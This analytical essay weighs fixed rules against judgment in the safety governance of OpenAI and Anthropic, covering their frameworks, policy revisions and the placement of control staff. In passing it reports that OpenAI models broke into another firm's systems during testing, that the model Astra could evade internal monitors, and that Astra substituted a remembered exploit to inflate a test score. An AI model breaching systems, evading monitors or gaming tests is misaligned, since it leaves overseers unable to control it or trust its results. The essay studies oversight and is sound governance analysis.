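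The framework did matter, though. OpenAI had promised in it to add extra safeguards during development for any model it forecast would reach Critical, and it did add them. It had published the threshold almost sixteen months earlier, so nobody had to argue in August about how much hacking ability is too much. OpenAI told the public and restricted the work within a day of an internal finding. It is hard to imagine a company acting that quickly if it first had to agree on what the finding meant.

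Most of the other decisions relied on judgment. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it can release a model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both tests are standards in Kaplow's terms. The decision to release Astra was not obvious, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also described the slowdown as a matter of judgment. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it "felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

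The two-week training pause complicates the case for fixed rules. OpenAI tied the pause to the break-in, and no threshold in the framework required it. Managers under commercial pressure therefore chose caution without a rule, at what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". This was one decision, made just after the company's models had attacked another firm, so it is weak evidence of how managers would handle an ordinary launch. But it means that nobody can credit the whole slowdown to the framework, and OpenAI might have restricted Astra after the break-in even without one.

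The framework also lacks the enforcing officer this view calls for. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse the decision. According to the Financial Times, at the end of July, shortly before the Astra finding, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and split its work among other teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

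A less famous rule from the same month better illustrates the case for fixed rules. OpenAI's new monitoring system sends its highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams when an AI model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue, and a reviewer can later check the times in the log to see whether the rule was followed. OpenAI has not published how often staff have paused work under this rule, so its effect is unknown.

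### Rules that go stale

The main objection to fixed rules is that AI changes too fast for them. In the testing model, if the average need drifts by d weeks after someone writes the rule, the rule's loss rises from s² to s² + d². In the case with similar models, the loss started at 9 for the rule and 16 for discretion, so the rule does better until d² reaches 7, a drift of about 2.6 weeks. If the need grows by one week every six months, that takes about 16 months, and the yearly review that OpenAI promises in its framework would be enough. If the need grows twice as fast, the rule becomes worse than discretion after about eight months, before the first review.

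The real pace looks closer to the faster case. OpenAI launched its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first Critical one in September. Particular tests went out of date even sooner. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for the September launch, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to identify High capability because its models had outgrown them. Astra also scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the result. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled an older one and used that instead. A rule that set a pass mark on this test would have relied on a score that partly measured recall.

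The framework's definition of Critical cyber capability held up better than some other parts. OpenAI published it in April 2025 and could still use it to judge Astra in 2026, because it describes what a model can do without naming a test. The framework failed on the response, which OpenAI had left for later. A company could keep definitions like this one fixed, let its technical staff replace the tests, and write down what has to stop at each level before any model approaches that level.

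A developer with fixed rules would still have to revise them occasionally, and revisions are the easiest way for commercial pressure to influence the rules again. One safeguard would be to apply stricter rules immediately but delay looser ones until the next model. An officer could then hold a model about to launch to the rules in force when its training began.

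## The case for judgment over rules

A company can revise a rule only after someone notices that it no longer fits. People who put judgment first think that noticing this is the main part of keeping a dangerous technology safe, and that companies should hire and promote people who do it well. In the biology case, the two testers doubted the score even though the policy did not require them to.

### Which risks rules can control

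Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, argued that companies should match their controls to the kind of threat they face. They begin with Tony Hayward, who promised to make safety his top priority when he became chief executive of the oil company BP in 2007. His new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. As Kaplan and Mikes recount, a US commission blamed management failures that left people unable to identify, evaluate and communicate the risks they faced. The coffee rule was sensible, but enforcing it could not tell BP whether the well was safe.

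Kaplan and Mikes divide risks into three categories. Preventable risks, such as an employee's unauthorised actions, arise inside the company and bring it no benefit, and rules work well against them. Strategy risks are those a company accepts to earn something, as a bank does with every loan. "All interesting strategies have some kind of risk," Kaplan said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Gaining a New Understanding of Risk*. A rule that removed these risks would also remove the business, so Kaplan and Mikes want managers to discuss them openly. External risks, such as natural disasters and political shifts, are beyond the company's control, so it can only prepare for them, with tools such as stress tests and scenario analysis.

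An AI developer faces all three kinds of risk. The developer gains nothing if an engineer copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, onto a personal laptop, so a flat ban backed by technical locks is the right response. Releasing the model in the biology case is a strategy risk, because the developer wants the revenue and accepts some chance that the model will help someone build a weapon. A rule can require a test, but someone still has to decide whether the 20 percent estimate is sound and whether the release is worth the risk. The external risk is that a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model without safeguards. The developer cannot forbid this, but it can plan its response.

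Some AI risks fit the scheme badly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the risk counted as preventable because it came from inside OpenAI and brought the company no benefit. But it would have been hard to write the right rule before anyone had seen a model do this. *Imagining Unimaginable Risks* (2022), from NC State's ERM Initiative, summarises Kaplan and Mikes's later work with Herman Leonard on "novel risks", which seem improbable, arise from an unlucky combination of events or are larger than anything before them.

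*Managing Risks* supports its scheme mostly with examples of companies, including JP Morgan, whose risk management it praises. An editors' note added to the article reports that the bank revealed significant trading losses after the issue went to press. The losses show that a company admired for its risk discussions can still miss a large risk, though one case doesn't refute the argument.

### When risk management becomes paperwork

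Risk managers can fill in forms as mechanically as anyone else. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), the accounting professor Michael Power attributed part of the 2008 financial crisis to an impoverished idea of risk appetite. He wanted boards to see risk appetite as the result of a continuing process inside the company that involves values as much as metrics.

Power mainly criticized enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of a company's risks in one system. Power said it had come to follow the "logic of the audit trail". Staff who work this way concentrate on giving each risk an entry, an owner, a rating and a control that a later reviewer can follow. Dangers that arise from connections between departments or firms are hard to record this way, and those were the ones that mattered in 2008. Power concluded that the security such a system provides is limited at best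 and illusory at worst.

This argument counts against fixed rules, which generate records, but also weakens a simple case for judgment. A risk manager in the biology case could enter "biology: medium; owner: research lead; control: test passed" in a register and never speak to the testers. The company would then have a risk management function but exercise no more judgment than before. In *Artefacts of risk management*, Power described practitioners as sometimes resisting and sometimes succumbing to the pressure to make everything auditable. Advocates of judgment therefore need to explain what, beyond a new job title, would help staff resist that pressure.

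### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The clearest move from rules towards judgment at an AI company is Anthropic's revision of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have in place a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If its models became too capable for its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The second version, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

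The policy's first year produced evidence for both sides. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and found that the extra time had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often but less thoroughly. But Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts at a task. The biology case had almost exactly the same gap, which a compliance officer with a more specific rule would have caught.

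Thresholds were harder to apply than deadlines. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
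|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops if its safeguards are not ready, whatever its competitors do | Anthropic commits to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures |
| Safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls, with the higher levels largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the developer has contained the risk |
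| Measures too hard for one company | Anthropic's own obligation | Recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Planned improvements | Requirements for reaching the next level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are not binding and which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of risk |

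The first of the three reasons in Anthropic's (2026) announcement was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

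The second reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. The third reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation, so no government was likely to impose the same requirements on everyone.

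Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. A board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

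Only the point about ambiguous thresholds supports judgment over rules. The others are about which developers a rule binds, and a rule that applied to every developer would address them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to agree. In November 2026 he proposed that the law should make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic wants fixed rules for the whole industry but room to use its own judgment when it acts alone.

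The new policy has produced some results. One roadmap goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic completed this in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The policy's easiest success to see therefore came from a goal much like a rule, with a deadline and a defined comparison.

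The Risk Reports rely more on argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case about misaligned models on eight main claims, including that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is "very unlikely". It also lists ways the analysis could be wrong. Readers can dispute each claim separately. Power would presumably ask whether these claims have ever changed a decision at Anthropic.

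### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to models that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists.

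The threshold for automated AI research was the hardest to define. In February, a model met it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers could not tell whether "progress" meant progress in AI itself or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the former. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, clarified that AI tools do not count if they merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

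Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models normally grows ninefold a year. Without help from AI it would now grow only threefold, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two threefold increases make a ninefold one, yet this would not count as dramatic acceleration under the July wording. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Advocates of judgment would say that nobody could have written a good definition in 2023, and advocates of rules would reply that Anthropic keeps redefining the danger as its models get closer to it.

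### The dispute over the change

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Criticism grew when the company went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and says that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, so they did not all agree on how strict the rules should be.

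The February change can fairly be said to have "weakened" the policy, but not "quietly", because Anthropic announced it and published its reasons. "Quietly" better describes a change in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that theft was not the main route to the harms in question. That may be right, but outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic would have reached this conclusion if the original standard had been easy to meet.

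Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He acknowledged "many mistakes" but argued that the record vindicates the company's strategy, because Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic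 is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

Together with OpenAI's two-week training pause in August, this is the best evidence, though still limited, that developers will sometimes stop when no fixed threshold requires it. Anthropic was under heavy public criticism, and its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, so the delay may have hurt it less than Amodei's description suggests. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the end of the pause also depends on its own judgment.

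### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Robinson had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Robinson wanted to look beneath specific rules and new laws, at the culture of the companies.

Robinson objected that OpenAI learns by trial and error, releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson gave the Hugging Face break-in as one example. Robinson also argued that the company rushes from launch to launch with too little room for care,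 and that AI companies lack the experience and rigour of high-hazard industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This hardly answers Robinson's criticism that OpenAI makes its improvements after something has gone wrong.

The essay supports judgment over rules only in part. It is good evidence that a framework cannot make a company careful, since it comes from the person who led the drafting of one. But nuclear plant operators follow written procedures step by step, and inspectors check that they do. Operators are also supposed to stop and ask when a procedure does not fit the situation. A developer that imitated this would have more rules than it has now, and more people willing to question them.

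Robinson's argument also counts against judgment learned from outcomes. Experts usually improve by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, which is what OpenAI means by "iterative deployment". This is a reasonable way to learn how often a chatbot gives rude answers, but a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Telling judgment from convenience

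The main objection to judgment is that outsiders cannot distinguish it from convenience. A developer that honestly concludes a model is safe and one that just wants to launch will both release the model and publish reasons. A fixed rule is supposed to remove the bias toward launching.

A long record gives outsiders some evidence of whether a developer is honest. Suppose they think it equally likely that a developer is honest or self-serving. An honest developer would delay three in ten of its risky models, while a self-serving one would delay one in twenty, for show. After a single delay, the probability that the developer is honest rises from 50 to 86 percent. If it instead launches five risky models without delay, the probability falls to 18 percent. But if delays please investors, as the rise in Anthropic's shares suggests, a self-serving developer will delay more often. If it delays two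 in ten, one delay raises the probability only to 60 percent.

A better answer is to have people record their judgments before they know the result. In the biology case, the risk manager could write down the 20 percent estimate and the reasons for it before launch, and the testers could later run the full test with search tools and repeated attempts. Suppose the team makes 20 such estimates, each of 20 percent, covering several models and several dangers. If the estimates are accurate, about four of the true scores should be over the threshold. If ten or more are, the team has almost certainly been too optimistic, because that would happen only about once in 400 times with accurate and independent estimates.

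This works for estimates of what a model can do, because they can be checked within weeks, but not for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe or for the decision to accept that risk. The only check on those is the judgment of someone else, who must have no stake in the launch.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy also requires an outside review, but only if a Risk Report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is past that threshold, so it largely controls whether a review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained powers in April 2026 that partly correct this. It can request an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs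 its approval for the choice of reviewers.

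## Whether control staff should stand apart from the teams that build models

Outside reviewers usually see a model late, through the developer's own report. Before that, only the company's employees can check the model, and the company has to decide whether they work for the research leaders or for someone else. Staff in a separate office can object more freely, but testers inside the development team are more likely to know about problems.

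### Who holds the posts

On 22 October 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had appointed Scott Schools as chief compliance officer. Schools came from a similar post at Uber and had earlier been a senior official at the US Justice Department. He was the first person to hold the job at OpenAI, which wanted help adapting to new AI regulation around the world, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Former Uber Executive as Chief Compliance Officer* (2024).

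OpenAI said that Schools would work with teams across the company and "collaborate with our Board of Directors". It did not say whom he reports to, or whether he can take a concern to the board without the chief executive's agreement. The announcement quotes only Schools and the general counsel, Che Chang, so compliance may well report to the legal department. Compliance officers at banks have largely rejected that arrangement. Chang mentioned integrity and changing regulation, but OpenAI did not mention any role for Schools in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

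The people who do judge that have changed more often. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. The Safety Advisory Group also changes its chair every year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

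| Company | Post or body | Who holds it | Route upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief compliance officer | Scott Schools, from October 2024 | Works with the board; OpenAI named no superior when it appointed him |
| OpenAI | Head of safety | Saachi Jain, from July 2026, at first as interim head | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro until summer 2026; OpenAI named no successor when it confirmed the new structure in August | Leads for separate subjects report to Jain |
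| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal was chair in April 2025 | Advises the chief executive |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, chair from September 2024 | Advises the full board, of which Kolter is a member |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, from October 2024 | Decides together with the chief executive |

Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer when he took on the second role, so he helps decide whether safeguards are good enough for models that his research colleagues want to build. The Basel Committee objects to this kind of double role at banks.

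A route to the board helps a control officer only if the board is willing to overrule management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document for its share offering, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. An officer who complained to the board about management would therefore be addressing two of the company's most senior managers, though the Trust would have elected most of the directors.

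Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its Responsible Scaling Policy on its transparency page. It therefore has separate documents for compliance and risk management, which is easier than having separate staff for each.

Large technology companies have more of the traditional offices. In 2022 Schuett found that they all seemed to have internal auditors, but that these auditors often neglected the harm AI could do to society. In a later paper on internal audit, Schuett described the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. Schuett also suggested that ethics boards such as Microsoft's Aether Committee and Facebook's Oversight Board could do some of an internal auditor's work if they were independent of management.

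### The offices Schuett would create

In Schuett's scheme, a chief risk officer is responsible for the whole risk management process and reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. A chief compliance officer or chief legal officer runs compliance, and the head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee. Schuett also advises AI companies against giving oversight to their technical safety teams, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI has done.

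Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for most of what they know. If the chief risk officer tells them that a model's risk is low, they can do little to check. The head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it. When Schuett looked at public information in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not seem to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. They may have had similar arrangements under other names, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does part of what a risk committee would do.

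The people who develop a model often run many of its tests, and they have a strong incentive to explain away a worrying result. Schuett would therefore have auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased readings. Auditors could also try to predict later results from early ones. If their predictions kept failing, the board would learn not to rely too much on a single good score.

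Schuett would also like auditors to be a contact point for whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. An auditor could take the matter to the board without making sensitive information public. Such a dispute has become less hypothetical. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the dangers of self-policing.

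Separate offices have drawbacks, and Schuett concedes several of them. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so an independent office could lack the expertise to raise useful objections.

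The pace of model releases is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come roughly 110 days apart. At that rate, an auditor who examined one release a year would miss about two in three. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking different things at different intervals, since decision rights and escalation routes change much more slowly than models. They also favour a mixed team, in which an internal chief audit executive can bring in outside specialists and control how much confidential material each of them sees.

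There is little evidence that separating control staff from development teams reduces harm. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, cited by Schuett, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but a false sense of security would produce the same answers.

### Control work inside the development team

In the memo about the new reporting line, Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This is reasonable, because changing the training data or adding a test is easier while a model is still in training than in the week before launch. If a separate office waits for a finished file before it reviews a model, any objection it raises will cause a delay.

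Embedded staff also know more, so they can tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a lack of effort in testing it, as the two uneasy testers could in the biology case. Schuett lists a lack of expertise among the known weaknesses of oversight staff at banks. The problem is probably worse at an AI developer, because the methods for testing a frontier model may have changed since the last launch, while a bank's risk manager can learn to read a loan book.

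The third argument is that if a separate office has to approve each launch, the development team may start to treat safety as that office's job and concentrate on preparing a file that will pass. If safety staff share the team's meetings and code, there is no gatekeeper to prepare a file for. But they may also come to share the team's deadlines and hopes, and the research leader may decide their promotions. According to The Next Web, critics of OpenAI's July change made a similar point, arguing that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product.

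Both sides can be right, because the board learns of a problem only if someone notices it and reports it. Suppose embedded testers notice 80 percent of serious flaws, but only 60 percent of their warnings get past the research leaders. The board then hears of 48 percent of the flaws. If a separate office notices only 50 percent but passes on 95 percent of its warnings, the board hears of 47.5 percent. With these invented figures, separating the staff makes little difference to how many serious flaws the board hears about.

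Fixing the weak point of the chosen arrangement matters much more than which arrangement the company chooses. If embedded testers can write directly to the board, and someone outside research sets their pay, perhaps 90 percent of their warnings reach the board, which then hears of 72 percent of the flaws. If the separate office hires engineers and gets full access to test logs, it might notice 70 percent of the flaws, and the board would hear of about 67 percent. This comparison slightly understates the value of embedding, because embedded staff can also get many flaws fixed without involving the board.

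### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team was the company's closest equivalent to a risk management function for catastrophic harm. It assessed models for such risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning.

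Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stayed until about March 2025, when he became what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that all governance came under the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI filled the post again in February 2026, when Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to lead preparedness, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* records that Kolter still listed preparedness as a separate team when he described OpenAI's safety work at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company.

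None of the three heads stayed a full year. A risk manager needs time to learn which estimates have been too optimistic and which research leaders play down bad news, so this turnover would have weakened the team wherever it sat in the organization.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepared for catastrophic AI risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relied on the Financial Times, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company also called the change streamlining before its share offering. Both explanations can be true, but streamlining is about cost and focus and gives no reason to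 expect better safeguards.

OpenAI then denied the report, telling Constantin that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the post. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial.

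Scandinaro no longer leads the team, and the work continues under different leaders for different dangers. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not dispute this division. The dispute is over whether these leaders and their staff still form a team, and whether OpenAI divided the work in July or earlier. OpenAI had described a similar division to Obsolete more than a year before, which gives some support to its claim that little changed. But if Scandinaro's move was the only change, it is odd that Brockman called it a step towards deeper integration, though he may have been talking about the wider merger of safety and research.

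Who sees all the dangers together, and whom that person reports to, matters more than whether the word "team" still applies. OpenAI says that person is Jain. Jain reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. The denial is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI stopped assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not address the complaint that the people who assess them have lost independence.

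### What risk staff lost and gained

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's risk management function lost the one senior person whose whole job was catastrophic risk, and its remaining leaders moved under an executive who is also responsible for delivering research. If Chen's plan works, the function will have traded independence for an earlier say in how the company builds and launches models. Outsiders can see the lost independence much more easily than any added influence.

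The Astra finding tested the new arrangement about a week after the reported change. OpenAI restricted the work within a day, and a separate office could hardly have acted faster. This is the best evidence for integration so far, but OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the tests of Astra probably began under the old structure.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that some safety experts thought the models responsible for the break-in might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. A chief risk officer who reported to the board would have had to tell the directors in writing, within days, whether the models had reached that level. OpenAI's integrated staff may have done so, but the company's structure does not require anyone outside research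 to do it.

Schools's compliance post survived the changes in safety leadership, and new laws will give a chief compliance officer more to do. But there is no sign that compliance staff took over any of the authority that risk staff lost, and they may not even have been responsible for the company's own safety promises. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that it had been impossible to tell what OpenAI had promised about safety, whether it had kept the promise and who was working on it. Compliance officers ordinarily handle such questions. The employee may have left before Schools arrived, so OpenAI could have hired him to fix this problem.

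Critics often count the Preparedness dispute as the latest in a series of closures. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. In early 2026 it closed a mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August. These changes suggest that staff who raise broad concerns have an insecure place at OpenAI. They are weaker evidence about control functions, because Superalignment did research, the mission alignment team promoted the company's mission, and neither was responsible for approving launches.

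### Evidence that would settle the question

Staff numbers are the easiest evidence to find, but they are misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on artificial general intelligence safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety. The two figures are not comparable, because Kokotajlo counted people who studied the long-term dangers of very capable AI, while Kolter included those who build guardrails and write rules for the models' behaviour. It would be more useful to know how many people can stop a launch and who decides their pay.

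A count of vetoes and overruled advice would be a better measure of authority, but it also needs careful interpretation. If the chief executive never overrules the safety staff, they may be very persuasive, or they may recommend only what they expect the chief executive to accept. To tell these apart, the company would have to record each recommendation before the staff discuss it with management, then record their final advice and what happened. Suppose that safety staff want to delay five of 12 launches in their first drafts but only one in their final advice, which management always accepts. A record of only the final advice and the outcomes would show no disagreement, even though the staff had dropped four objections.

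Comparing launches before and after a reorganisation will at first provide little evidence of its effect. If a company delayed 3 of its last 12 launches under the old structure and none of the first 12 under the new one, the reorganisation might seem to have weakened control, but three delays spread at random over 24 launches would all fall in the first half about 11 percent of the time. Even at one launch a month, the 12 launches under the new structure would take a year, and the models would be more dangerous by the end of it.

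A developer could learn more quickly by planting flaws. It could weaken some tests or slip errors into their results, then see whether embedded testers or a separate office found more of the flaws and how many of the warnings reached a director. This would directly measure the two rates the argument depends on. With 60 planted flaws under each arrangement, a true difference as large as 48 versus 72 percent would show up clearly about four times in five. The staff would have to believe that the flaws were real and that a launch depended on them, because reporting a problem in a drill takes no courage. The developer would also have to correct every planted flaw in a model's safety tests before releasing the model.

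## Does compliance work crowd out risk judgment?

Compliance work crowds out risk judgment only if the same staff would judge risks better with fewer compliance duties. A developer that planted flaws in its own safety tests might find that staff miss most of them while their paperwork is perfect. People who distrust checklists would expect this, because they think box-checking displaces thinking. But this result wouldn't prove them right, because the staff may have been careless anyway.

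Defensive compliance is the work people do to prove that they are not to blame, whether or not it lowers risk. It is the kind of compliance work usually suspected of crowding out risk judgment. Outsiders find it hard to recognise because the same document can both protect people from blame and help lower risk. In the biology case, a log of every prompt would protect the testers if something went wrong later, and it would also let a risk manager see that they had used only plain prompts.

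### How checking could displace thinking

Compliance work can crowd out risk judgment most simply by taking up time. Suppose a tester has 40 hours before a launch decision, and each serious attempt to get the model to show a dangerous ability takes eight. The tester can make five attempts, or only three if a new reporting rule takes up 16 of those hours. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of revealing the ability, the chance of finding it drops from 67 to 49 percent. The company could avoid this by hiring someone else to fill in the forms, so the loss depends on whose hours the rule takes up.

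The wish to avoid blame can discourage testers from using their judgment even when they have plenty of time. A tester who runs the prescribed test and files the result has a good defence if the model later causes harm. If the tester instead spends the day on an unusual attack, they may find nothing and have little to show for the work, or find something and create a document that the company's lawyers may have to explain. Melwani described the same problem with compliance programmes at banks.

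A clean report can also make its readers stop worrying. How much it should reassure them depends on how often a dangerous model would get the same report. Suppose a board thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the plain-prompt test passes 95 percent of safe models and 90 percent of dangerous ones. After a pass, the board should lower its estimate only to 19 percent. A director who hears "passed, no breach" and lowers the estimate to 2 percent is more reassured than the test justifies.

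### What directors can be sued for

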